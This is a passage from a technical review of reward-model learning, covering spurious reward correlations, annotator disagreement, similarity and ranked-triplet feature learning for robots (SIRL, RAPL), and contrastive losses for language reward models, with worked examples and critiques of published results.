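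- **Partial observation.** When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success was 4%. With full observation it was 97%, in a better-performing set-up than the one in the table. A policy that also could not observe the food, but that trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time.

Policies failed at Itch Scratching even with full observation, perfect labels and no distractors. Success rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. The reward model already had enough information to compute this feature but had not learned to do so from comparisons. Even after fifty rounds of new comparisons, each including ten attempts by the latest policy, the policies still performed poorly, although accuracy remained high.

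### Later tests of reward confusion

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) later tried choosing the comparisons more carefully. For *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, they built six small grid-world tasks with planted correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there in every recorded attempt, calm water predicts success just as well as being at the goal does.

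The IMPEC method estimates which attempt would be most informative about the reward network's weights, then collects comparisons until it can place that attempt in a complete ranking. In a task with lava cells, policies earned an average return of 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with standard training, over five runs each. Most of the difference came from how many runs learned the spurious goal. The evidence is weak, since the researchers report p-values of up to 0.1, and every method did badly in a task about finding the right door. The researchers also chose a low noise level for the labels, which implies that a simulated person provided them.

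*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) introduced a similar ambiguity in text. Each example listed five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the correct choice was the odd one out. If every training list consists of four fruits and one other food, the rule "not a fruit" always picks the correct answer. On a list of four vegetables and a dessert, the rule fits all five foods and can't identify the odd one out. Reward models trained only on the first category often scored about 20% on a new one, the rate expected from guessing. Models also trained on unlabelled lists from the new category learned the intended rule. Those lists contained no preferences, but they exposed the model to inputs on which the shortcut fails.

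### When no single score fits the annotators

The examples so far assume that a correct score exists. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers annotators who want different things. Each annotator has their own score for every answer and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. Training pools their labels, so the reward model has to predict p, the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another, averaged over annotators.

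The score must be a function of h, though the head can take any form. Answers with the same hidden state therefore get the same score. Let p_h be the average of p over all pairs that have the same two hidden states, and let q = σ(r − r′) be the model's prediction. The excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every p. Dong and colleagues prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

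excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p_h) + average of KL(p_h ‖ q)

KL(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far the probability b is from a, and is zero only when they are equal. The first part, the embedding loss, is the information lost when the backbone gives different answers the same hidden state. The second part, the agreement cost, is the failure of any score to match the preferences that can still be recovered from h.

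One example has three answers with two binary features: y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1). Two-thirds of pooled preferences favour y₁ over y₂, two-thirds favour y₂ over y₃, and two-thirds favour y₃ over y₁. Three equal groups of annotators with firm rankings y₁ > y₂ > y₃, y₂ > y₃ > y₁ and y₃ > y₁ > y₂ would produce these proportions, even though each annotator is consistent. With the model's choice noise, the proportions can approach two-thirds but not reach it.

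To match a preference of 2/3, the score difference must equal the log-odds, log(2/3 ÷ 1/3) = log 2. Going round the cycle, the three differences would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any score,

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

so no score can match all three preferences.

If the backbone encodes only the first feature, y₁ and y₃ have the same hidden state. The pairs y₁–y₂ (preference 2/3) and y₃–y₂ (preference 1/3) then look identical, so p_h is 1/2 for both. It is also 1/2 for y₁–y₃. Three equal scores fit these probabilities exactly, so the agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is KL(2/3 ‖ 1/2), about 0.057 per pair. If the backbone encodes both features, the embedding loss is zero. By symmetry, the best scores are still equal, so the agreement cost rises to 0.057 per pair and the total loss is unchanged.

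The score that training produces also depends on how often each pair is compared. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no score fits the preferences, the Bradley–Terry loss finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If nearly all the comparisons in the cycle are between y₁ and y₂, the fit sets r₁ − r₂ to about log 2 and splits the remaining error equally between the other two pairs, which gives the order y₁, y₃, y₂. Comparing a different pair most often would give a different order from the same annotators.

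### What the lower bound establishes

Dong and colleagues' general result is a lower bound on the excess loss for features of dimension d:

excess loss ≥ 2e_d + (ℓ²/2) · C_d

Here e_d is the average of (p − p_h)². C_d is a weighted probability that three random answers form a cycle in p_h, with each preference at least δ away from 1/2, and ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). For the three-answer example with both features, the bound is about 0.012. The actual excess loss is 0.038, averaged over all random draws, including the third that pair an answer with itself and add no excess loss.

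The argument assumes that the features are nested, so that answers with different hidden states at one dimension stay different at every higher dimension. This means e_d cannot rise as d grows. The argument also assumes that the predicted probabilities are no further from 1/2 than p_h is. Dong and colleagues call this second condition mild, but it can exclude the best-fitting score. If opinion on a pair of answers splits evenly, the condition forces their scores to tie, even when different scores would fit the other comparisons better.

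A lower bound on the cycle probability C_d provably rises with d, although C_d itself need not. The bound equals a constant minus 3e_d/δ². In the three-answer example, e_d is about 0.019 with one feature, and the bound is negative, and so uninformative, until e_d falls below about 0.0001. A further version of the bound assumes that an annotator's score changes gradually as the text changes. That assumption is doubtful for answers such as the two programs described earlier, where a single character decided whether the code worked.

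Dong and colleagues conclude that both the poorest and the richest features can be suboptimal, but the decomposition alone does not support this for the richest. If the richer features keep everything in the poorer ones, a head can ignore the additions and reproduce the old scores. The excess loss of a perfectly fitted head on the same data therefore never rises as features are added, though it may stay the same, as in the cycle.

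In their experiments, however, the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. They used synthetic data and three datasets of human judgements: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot answers). Ready-made sentence encoders turned the real items into features, and the researchers fitted one score to each group of items with the same features. On every dataset, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension grew. By the argument about nested features, the total can rise with dimension only if the score is imperfectly fitted or the features are not nested. Either can happen in practice, but neither is a general fact about how people disagree.

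The same study also examines whether training the features and the score together would find the best balance. It models joint training as a loop that fits the features and the reward to the current answers, shifts the distribution towards answers with higher scores, and repeats. Nothing in the loop guarantees that either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles falls. If the loop settles, all remaining answers must have the same score, since any difference would shift the distribution again. In a synthetic run of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose.

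This result provides little evidence about the usual case, in which engineers train the backbone and head together once on a fixed set of comparisons. The loop also lacks a penalty, included in most language-model training, that keeps answers close to those of a fixed reference model. With that penalty, the process can settle while scores still differ.

### Where the missing information can come from

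Adding features to a reward model gives it more ways to fit a single score, including wrong ones. In Reacher, the model with fewer inputs led to the better policy because the researchers had removed inputs that could be mistaken for signs of success. But they used the true reward function to choose which inputs to remove. Without that function, the choice has to be based on information from people or on an assumption.

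*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) first isolates hidden variables that it treats as free of bias, then trains the reward model only on those. Its theoretical guarantees hold only if its assumptions about how the data were generated are true, and comparisons alone cannot confirm those assumptions.

Extra labels can replace part of the assumption. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer both an average score and its own uncertainty. Comparisons cannot fix the scale of these values, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no preference probability. Two additional labels per answer fix the scale by indicating whether the answer's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer that exceeds them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.5 must have an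 average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The labels determine the scores but do not constrain the features that produce them.

When features are confounded, people can state the reason for a preference, as in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026). When people disagree, the data can record who gave each label. Neither kind of information determines the distances between hidden states. Judgements about which items people consider alike do give information about those distances, and could rule out the stretched version of model A. Even a complete set of such judgements would not distinguish the hidden states from a rotated version of them, because rotation preserves every distance.

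## Teaching distances with similarity judgements and ranked triplets

Between 2021 and 2024, several robotics groups used human judgements to shape the feature space, and most fitted the reward only afterwards.

Earlier work used comparisons to learn a feature and add it to those engineers had written. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with four hand-written features for a driving simulator: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding another car. They added a fifth, the output of a small neural network that received the car's lateral position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. The reward was a weighted sum of all five, and they trained the network and the weights on comparisons.

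Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons for training and validation and 75 for testing. The learned fifth feature raised test accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver except the one whose preferences the hand-written features already predicted best. One driver's learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, although a hand-written feature already covered heading. Comparisons can fill a gap in a list of features, but they don't specify which property is missing.

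### One similarity judgement and its loss

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the features by asking a person which two of three trajectories (recorded robot movements) were most similar, rather than which was best. One user may want a mug carried low over the table and another may want it high, but both care about height. Features that encode height can serve both, and only the reward computed from them has to change.

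A neural network turns each trajectory into a hidden state h, which has six numbers in SIRL. The distance between trajectories a and b is d(a, b) = ‖h_a − h_b‖². For an anchor a, a similar trajectory p and a dissimilar one n, the triplet loss is

max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0)

The margin α is the amount by which d(a, n) must exceed d(a, p) before the loss reaches zero. If d(a, p) = 1, d(a, n) = 1.5 and α = 1, the loss is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, because the dissimilar trajectory is further away by only half the margin.

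The person's answer does not single out an anchor, since the two similar trajectories have the same status. SIRL therefore uses each of them as the anchor in turn and adds the two losses:

loss = max(d(p₁, p₂) − d(p₁, n) + α, 0) + max(d(p₁, p₂) − d(p₂, n) + α, 0)

If n is at distance 2.2 from p₂, the second term is max(1 − 2.2 + 1, 0) = 0, and the total stays at 0.5.

While a term is above zero, it pulls p towards the anchor and pushes n away. These directions depend only on where the hidden states lie, whereas under the Bradley–Terry loss they depend on the reward head w. The margin α also keeps the network from giving every trajectory the same hidden state, because each term would then equal α.

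One such judgement can distinguish between feature spaces that give the same scores. In the toy example with correctness and length as features, stretching length by a factor of three left model A's scores unchanged. Suppose a person judges the two right answers to be more alike than either is to the short, wrong answer. With the original hidden states, the two right answers are 0.64 apart in squared distance, and the wrong one is 1 from the short, right answer and 1.64 from the long one. The loss with a margin of 1 is 0.64. After stretching, the three distances are 5.76, 1 and 6.76, and the loss is 5.76, so the judgement fits the original feature space better.

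Once the features are ready, SIRL freezes them and trains a small reward network on top, using one user's comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss.

### SIRL with simulated judges

The researchers first tested SIRL in two simulated environments, with a program in place of the person. GridRobot is a 5-by-5 grid with two obstacles and a laptop. Its four true features are the distances to the three objects and the angle at which the robot holds its load. JacoRobot is a simulated seven-joint arm at a table, and its features are height above the table, uprightness, distance to a laptop and distance to a person. The network received only the raw trajectory (19 numbers in GridRobot and 2,037 in JacoRobot), not these features.

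For each similarity query, the program computed the four features of all three trajectories and picked the closest two. For each preference query, it picked the trajectory with the higher true reward, a weighted sum of the same features. The researchers compared SIRL with features from four other sources:

- an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human data
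- preference comparisons from one simulated person who weighs all four features equally
- preference comparisons from 10 or 50 simulated people, with a separate reward for each person but shared early layers
- a network with random weights and no training.

SIRL and the preference-trained networks received the same number of answers, between 100 and 1,000. One test used linear regression to predict the four true features from the frozen hidden states. Another trained a reward model for each of 20 new reward functions on 10 to 190 comparisons, then measured each model's accuracy on held-out pairs.

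With 1,000 answers, SIRL did best on both tests in both environments. It needed that much data in JacoRobot, where 100 answers without autoencoder pretraining gave reward models no better than random. Features trained on comparisons did surprisingly badly, often leading to worse reward models than the network with random weights did. In GridRobot, splitting the comparisons among 50 simulated people produced features that predicted the true features less well than random weights did. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned spurious features from the comparisons.

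This is an easy test for SIRL because the simulated judge always measures similarity using all four features that define the test rewards and no others. The result shows that the loss can recover features from ideal answers.

### Ten real users

Real people's answers were far from ideal. Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries about JacoRobot. The researchers had reduced the task to two features, height above the table and distance to the laptop, and described both to the participants beforehand. They trained one shared feature space on all 1,000 answers. Each participant then received a scenario and answered 100 preference queries about it. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen made it better for the robot to stay high above the table.

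SIRL's hidden states predicted the two features about twice as well as random weights. Reward models built on them also predicted people's preferences more accurately (p = 0.025), but the advantage was much smaller than in simulation. The advantage was about the same size when the researchers left a person's own similarity answers out of the training data (p = 0.043). So different people can share the work of answering similarity queries, at least when they have heard the same description of what matters.

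Bobu and colleagues give several reasons for the smaller effect. The interface showed three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, and some users judged similarity differently depending on the viewpoint. Some also struggled to weigh one feature against the other. The preference labels were noisy, and replacing them with simulated ones slightly improved accuracy for both sets of features. The researchers add that by explaining the two features, they had almost "engineered" what participants noticed, so the study provides little evidence about which features people would use unprompted.

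The study compared SIRL only with random weights, which had been the best realistic alternative in simulation. It did not test whether 1,000 similarity answers from real people produce better features than 1,000 preferences from the same people.

### Ranked triplets in place of similarity judgements

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) kept the triplets but replaced the similarity question with a preference ranking. Its method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), takes camera images as input, whereas SIRL took positions and angles.

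They begin with a formal definition of representation alignment. For a network φ that turns videos into hidden states, let S_φ be the set of all ordered triplets of videos (i, j, k) for which

d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k))

This set contains every judgement of the form "j is more like i than k is" that follows from the hidden states. A person's representation of the task has a set S_H, and the robot's network has a set S_R. The alignment problem is to choose the robot's network to minimize ℓ(S_R, S_H), where ℓ is some measure of disagreement between the two sets, such as the share of triplets on which they differ. Only the order of the distances matters, so doubling every distance leaves the alignment unchanged.

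Nobody can observe S_H in full, so RAPL works from a sample. A person ranks three videos from best to worst, i > j > k. RAPL takes the best video as the anchor and assumes that j is more like it than k is. The probability of that triplet is

P = e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k))) = σ(d(i, k) − d(i, j))

With the same distances as before, 1 and 1.5, the probability is σ(0.5), or about 0.62. Training raises the probabilities of the triplets in the sample. The probability keeps rising as the gap widens, whereas SIRL's loss stops favoring a wider gap once the gap reaches the margin.

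The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the score r(video) = −d(video, best video). RAPL still learns from preferences, but it forces the score to be the negative distance from a good example.

### From distances to a reward

RAPL compares two videos by measuring the distance between their sequences of hidden states, with one hidden state per frame. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the best way to match one collection of items to another. Every frame in a video has equal weight, and a transport plan states how much of each frame's weight to match with each frame of the other video. For each plan, RAPL multiplies the distance between each pair of matched frames' hidden states by the weight matched, then adds up the results. The distance between the videos is the smallest total that any plan gives.

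Suppose a robot video and an expert video have two frames each, and each frame has weight ½. The robot's first frame is 0.1 from the expert's first frame and 0.9 from the second. Its second frame is 0.8 from the expert's first frame and 0.2 from the second. Matching the frames in order gives a total of ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.15, and the crossed matching gives 0.85. The distance between the videos is the smaller total, 0.15.

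The same calculation gives the reward. After training on triplets, RAPL freezes the network and compares the robot's behaviour with a video of preferred behaviour. The reward for frame t is

r(t) = −Σ c(t, t′) μ(t, t′)

where the sum runs over the frames t′ of the preferred video, c is the distance between two frames' hidden states, and μ is the cheapest plan. In the example, the two frames earn −0.05 and −0.10. In practice, RAPL solves an approximate version that is faster to compute and spreads the matches slightly. For each new robot video it picks the closest of ten expert demonstrations as the one to match.

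The design does not need a separate reward head to learn how to combine the features, so all the human labels can be used to train the features. However, exact optimal transport ignores the order of frames, so a video and the same video played backwards are at distance zero. A preference about the order of events can affect the reward only if single frames show what has already happened.

### RAPL in simulation

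The 2023 experiments used only simulated labels. A program drew three videos at random from a pool and ranked them by their true reward. The researchers had chosen the pool to cover the range of true rewards roughly evenly, which can't be done exactly without knowing the true reward.

X-Magical is a simple two-dimensional environment in which a robot pushes objects into a goal area. The simulated user wanted the robot and the objects to stay out of a forbidden zone in one task, and wanted the robot to push two objects at the same time in the other. The backbone was ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, with a new final layer that produced 32 numbers. Only this layer was trained on the 150 ranked triplets.

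Tian and colleagues compared RAPL with two other rewards. Direct reward prediction, the standard method, trained a score on the same 150 rankings. Temporal cycle-consistency trained the hidden states so that frames from the same stage of different successful videos matched. It needed 500 demonstrations and no preferences, and its reward was how close the current image was to an image of the completed task. Every policy received the true positions of the objects, so only the reward differed.

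Policies trained with RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time in the forbidden-zone task and 60% in the pushing task, about as often as policies trained on the true reward. The reward based on temporal cycle-consistency rose as the objects neared the goal, even when the robot crossed the forbidden zone. Direct reward prediction was also competitive in this simple environment.

In a more realistic simulator, a Franka robot arm had to push objects together across a table. RAPL again roughly matched the true reward, succeeding about 70% of the time, while no other learned reward got much above 10%. In a cluttered version, the user wanted the arm to push only the rectangular blocks, and the colours of the objects were irrelevant. RAPL reached about 65% and the alternatives about 10% at most. With fewer triplets for the first task, RAPL's success rate fell gradually, to about 65% with 100, 58% with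 50 and 45% with 25. Direct prediction improved when the researchers doubled its data to 300 rankings but remained far behind.

The table shows how well each learned reward followed the true reward over time, as an average rank correlation across 100 videos. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rewards were learned only from videos of the Franka robot arm, and Kuka is a different arm.

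| Features and reward | Franka, pushing together | Franka, clutter | Kuka, pushing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet features, optimal transport | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Masked-image features tuned on task images, optimal transport | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The third row is the most informative comparison. Its method uses the same ResNet-18 and the same kind of reward as RAPL, but no human judgements about the task. Its correlations are close to zero, so optimal transport did not produce RAPL's result without the triplets.

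RAPL's advantage over direct prediction is harder to interpret. Its reward draws on ten expert videos that direct prediction never used, and no experiment combined the optimal-transport reward with features trained on ordinary comparisons. RAPL's lead could therefore come from better features, the expert videos, or both. Heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to the hidden states show that direct prediction emphasized the arm and the background, while RAPL emphasized the objects and the goal. This supports the explanation that RAPL learned better features, though heat maps are only a rough guide to what a network encodes.

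### Moving the reward to another robot body

A reward tied to one robot's appearance would be useless for another. Tian and colleagues trained RAPL on one robot and used the frozen reward, without further labels, to train a policy for a different one. Policies for the new robots again did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the other learned rewards had trouble scoring above zero.

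In X-Magical, the training videos showed a short stick that had trouble keeping two objects together. The policy for the short stick succeeded about 60% of the time. A policy trained with the same reward for a longer stick succeeded about 80% of the time, as expected if the reward depended on the objects and not on the stick. On the Kuka arm, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.59 to 0.47, so the learned reward probably still depended somewhat on the robot's appearance.

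### Twenty rankings on real robots

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested RAPL with real human labels on a physical Franka arm. The user wanted the arm to pick up a cup by the handle, hold a bag of chips by the edge, and lift a fork by its handle and lower it gently into a bowl. For each task, the researchers trained a policy on 100 demonstrations that included good and bad ways of doing it. The user then ranked videos of the policy's behaviour.

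Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. RAPL trained its features on 20 rankings, then used the resulting reward to generate 200 synthetic ones. The researchers updated the policy on the synthetic rankings using direct preference optimization, which requires neither a simulator nor reinforcement learning. The user then judged the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 different set-ups. The table gives the share judged good.

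| Task | Before the update | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct prediction, 20 | Direct prediction, 60 | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

RAPL with 20 human rankings and the 100 hand-made rankings both averaged 0.67 across the tasks. The claim that RAPL needs a fifth of the human data is based on this result. Direct prediction averaged 0.27 with the same 20 rankings, no better than the original policy, and 0.5 with 60.

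A difference of 0.1 is one or two of the 15 trials, so these results cannot establish exactly how many fewer labels RAPL needs. RAPL's large improvement on the cup task is more convincing than its comparison with the 100 labels on any one task. On the chips task, a reward based on temporal cycle-consistency scored 0.6 without any preference labels for its features. Even so, these results use real rankings and judgements of the final behaviour, which the 2023 experiments lacked.

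### When the demonstrations vary in quality

Ranked triplets did much worse in a study of videos that included many failures. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) used an X-Magical task of pushing three blocks into the goal area. They made the videos by adding random actions to well-trained policies for three robot bodies, and tested the rewards on a fourth body, the medium stick. All labels came from the true reward.

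The triplet method XTriplets used Euclidean distance, whereas RAPL used optimal transport. Its reward was based on how close the current frame was to the average hidden state of known goal images, so it did not match whole videos. It drew 128,000 triplets during training, with repeats, while direct reward prediction used 5,000 comparisons.

On the medium stick, XTriplets ranked 67% of video pairs correctly, compared with 85% for direct prediction. On the short stick, XTriplets ranked 55% correctly and direct prediction 84%. The short stick was one of the bodies used in training, so poor transfer to new bodies doesn't fully explain XTriplets' lower accuracy. Policies trained with XTriplets also performed poorly.

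Mattson and colleagues suspect that either the mixed-quality videos or the change of distance is the cause. Another possible cause is their formula. As printed, it compares the distance between the best and middle videos with the distance between the middle and worst videos. But a ranking doesn't imply that the middle video is more like the best than the worst. With true rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0.1, the middle video is much closer in value to the worst. The text describes the best video as the anchor, as in RAPL, so the formula may be a misprint. If the code followed the printed formula, many of the triplets were wrong.

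In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a distance to a fixed goal point on ordinary comparisons. This produced almost the same policies as predicting the reward directly, so turning the score into a distance brought no benefit there. If RAPL's advantage is general, it must come from the triplets, the matching of whole videos, or the demonstrations.

Distances based on time also depended on the quality of the videos. Temporal cycle-consistency produced the best policies when every training video showed a success. On the mixed set, its policies failed to bring even one block near the goal. Sorting the videos into 18 groups by quality and matching stages only within each group restored most of the performance. This would require about 600 ratings from a person, versus 5,000 comparisons for direct prediction, although the ratings here were simulated.

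*Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) combined time with preferences in one training run. One loss makes the squared distance between two hidden states match the number of steps the robot took between them. Another applies a triplet loss to the predicted rewards, using unlabelled trajectories as anchors on the optimistic assumption that a person would prefer them. In a simulated walking task with up to 1,000 scripted labels, these losses raised the policy's return from about 400 with the standard loss to nearly 980, the return reached with the true reward. Each loss also helped on its own, so time can be useful for structuring the features even though it contains no information about what people want.

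### Similarity or preference?

SIRL and RAPL differ on what people should judge. Bobu and colleagues argue that preferences teach features poorly because a person's current goal may ignore features that matter for other goals. Tian and colleagues think the features should capture what matters to this user in this task, and that preferences contain this information.

One objection to RAPL is that its triplets pull together behaviours that are equally good for different reasons. To test this, suppose a robot carries a mug past a laptop, and the user cares equally about staying clear of the laptop and keeping the mug upright.

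| Video | Clearance | Uprightness | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Someone who judges similarity by these two features would pair A with C, since both movements keep clear of the laptop and tip the mug. The squared distance between A and C is 0.04, compared with 1.81 between A and B. But the user ranks the videos A > B > C, and under RAPL this ranking means that B is more similar to A than C is. If the hidden state held exactly these two features, RAPL's formula with squared distances would give that triplet a probability of only 0.15. Training would then move A and B closer together and C farther from A.

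The objection also holds in general. A hidden state that encodes only a video's value to the user fits every triplet that a consistent ranking can produce, because the middle video's value always lies between those of the other two. The network can therefore fit the labels without representing the reasons for a preference separately.

Whether this does harm depends on what the features are for. For this user, A and B deserve nearly the same score, so merging them does little harm. Another user might care only about spills and consider B far better than A. No reward head could express that preference if the hidden state contained only the first user's values.

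RAPL's design partly limits the problem. In the simulations, it trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, which may be unable to reduce the features to a single value. Conflicts like the one above are also rarer when the anchor is close to ideal, since a video must then be good in both respects to be nearly as valuable. But the 2023 experiments drew triplets at random from videos spread evenly over the range of rewards. The best of three such videos lies on average only three-quarters of the way up that range, so anchors with serious flaws were common.

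RAPL's published results cannot show how much merging occurred, because each experiment used the same preferences for training and testing. Switching to a new robot body changes how the videos look but not the user's priorities. SIRL's experiments included a harder test with 20 new reward functions, and features trained on one simulated person's comparisons did worse there, but those features were trained with the standard preference loss, not RAPL's. A fair test of RAPL would train its features on one user's rankings and then fit rewards for users with other priorities.

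Similarity judgements have a related weakness when several features change at once. A person has to decide which difference counts more, and that decision may depend on what they currently want. The participants who struggled to weigh height against distance from the laptop faced this problem with only two features. People may also judge by properties that no reward will use, such as an object's colour, unless someone tells them what to look for.

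The human evidence is stronger for preference rankings when teaching one robot how one user wants a task done, since 20 human rankings were enough to change a physical robot's behaviour. Similarity judgements are the better-founded choice for features that many users will share, because they can separate behaviours that one user happens to value equally. But the human evidence for this use is so far limited to ten participants, two features and a modest gain over random weights.

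## Extra losses on the hidden states of language reward models

The robotics methods used extra human judgements to shape the features. In 2024, several groups working on language models tried to improve the features using only the comparisons they already had, by adding a second loss to the Bradley–Terry loss. Some of these losses move hidden states apart to make good and bad answers easier to distinguish, while others keep them close to what the backbone learned in pretraining.

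### Goal states inside an answer

The standard loss acts on the hidden state at an answer's last token. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) added a loss that also acts on earlier tokens. The idea comes from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how likely each action is to lead to a given goal. Here each token counts as an action, and a goal is a hidden state from an answer.

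For each comparison, the training code draws two pairs of tokens at random:

1. The positive pair is a token i from the chosen answer and a later token j from the same answer. The hidden state h_j is the goal that h_i should resemble.
2. The negative pair is a token m from the chosen answer and a token n from anywhere in the rejected answer. The hidden state h_n is the goal that h_m should not resemble.

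The added loss is

contrastive loss = −log σ(cos(h_i, h_j)) − log(1 − σ(cos(h_m, h_n)))

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. (The printed formula lacks the minus signs that minimizing it requires.) The total loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.5 times this one. If the positive pair has a similarity of 0.8 and the negative pair 0.2, the contrastive loss is 0.37 + 0.80 = 1.17. Its lowest possible value is 0.63, with similarities of 1 and −1.

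Like the triplet losses used in robotics, this loss can change features that the reward head ignores. Because the backbone processes text from left to right, two answers that begin with the same words have identical hidden states for those words. A negative pair taken from these shared states pushes apart the same states that positive pairs pull together, so the loss can separate the answers only after their texts diverge.

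The loss adds no information about why an answer won, so if correctness and length are correlated in the training data, it can separate the hidden states by correctness or by length.

### What the goal-conditioned loss gained in mathematics

The mathematics experiments used no human preferences. Mixtral-8x7B had written solutions to 12,518 problems from the training sets of GSM8k and MATH. Nath and colleagues formed 257,584 pairs from these, each with one solution that reached the right final answer and one that did not. The backbone was a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model already tuned for mathematics.

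The table gives each reward model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked correct solution scores higher than a randomly picked incorrect one. The last five test sets contain kinds of problems that are not in the training data.

| Test set | Standard loss | Goal-conditioned loss | Goals from arbitrary answers | Goals from the last tenth of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.841 |
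| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 | 0.696 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 | 0.821 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 | 0.775 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 | 0.860 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.729 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 | 0.761 |

The goal-conditioned loss beat the standard loss on every test set, by 0.09 on MATH and by about 0.04 on average on the five unfamiliar sets. But when the researchers drew goal states from answers to any problem, not just the same one, the model did worse than the standard model on five of the seven sets. Two solutions to the same problem share a topic and much of their wording, so telling them apart requires features closer to correctness, while solutions to different problems also differ in many ways that don't matter.

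Some of the variation is probably noise. Restricting goals to the last tenth of an answer lowered the MAWPS result to 0.729, but restricting both tokens of each pair to the last tenth raised it to 0.831. Nath and colleagues list one random seed for training the reward models, so small differences between versions mean little.

The better scores carried over to policy training. The researchers trained a policy on each reward model and checked the policy's final answers, which didn't require a model as judge. Policies trained with the goal-conditioned reward were 1.7 percentage points more accurate on average over four runs. They were still more accurate on all seven sets when training ran five times as long. The standard reward model's policies didn't collapse in the longer run either, so the experiment provides no evidence that the new loss prevents reward hacking.

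### Filtering, error localisation and steering

After training, the hidden states can also be used to rate an unfinished answer. Nath and colleagues averaged the last-token hidden states of all the chosen answers in the training data to get a single goal state. The cosine similarity between this goal state and the hidden state at each token estimates how promising the answer is so far.

They applied this rating to 50 sampled solutions per problem, discarded any solution whose similarity fell below zero at any token, and took a majority vote among the rest. On MATH, the vote's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.6%, and stopping each discarded solution at its first negative token would have avoided generating 55.6% of the text. On GSM8k, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.0%, and stopping early would have avoided generating 25.5% of the text.

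The similarity adds little information to the ordinary score. With a linear head, its correlation with the score for a partial solution was at least 0.98. Voting among the five complete solutions with the highest ordinary scores gave 59.7% on MATH, about the same as filtering. The main benefit of filtering is therefore that it reduces the amount of text generated. The high correlation also means that an unfinished answer can score well if it looks likely to end well.

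Only examples support the claim that the similarity locates errors. In one, a shopper buys three dozen donuts at $68 per dozen, and the similarity drops at the step where the solution mistakenly multiplies the price per dozen by the number of donuts in a dozen. In other examples, the similarity is noisy and fails to pick out the mistake. The researchers did not measure how often the drop coincides with the first error, so the method needs further testing before anyone could rely on it to find errors.

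They also trained reward models on Helpful-Harmless, a collection of about 169,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, using Llama 3 8B as the backbone. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. This is the study's only test of agreement with human preferences.

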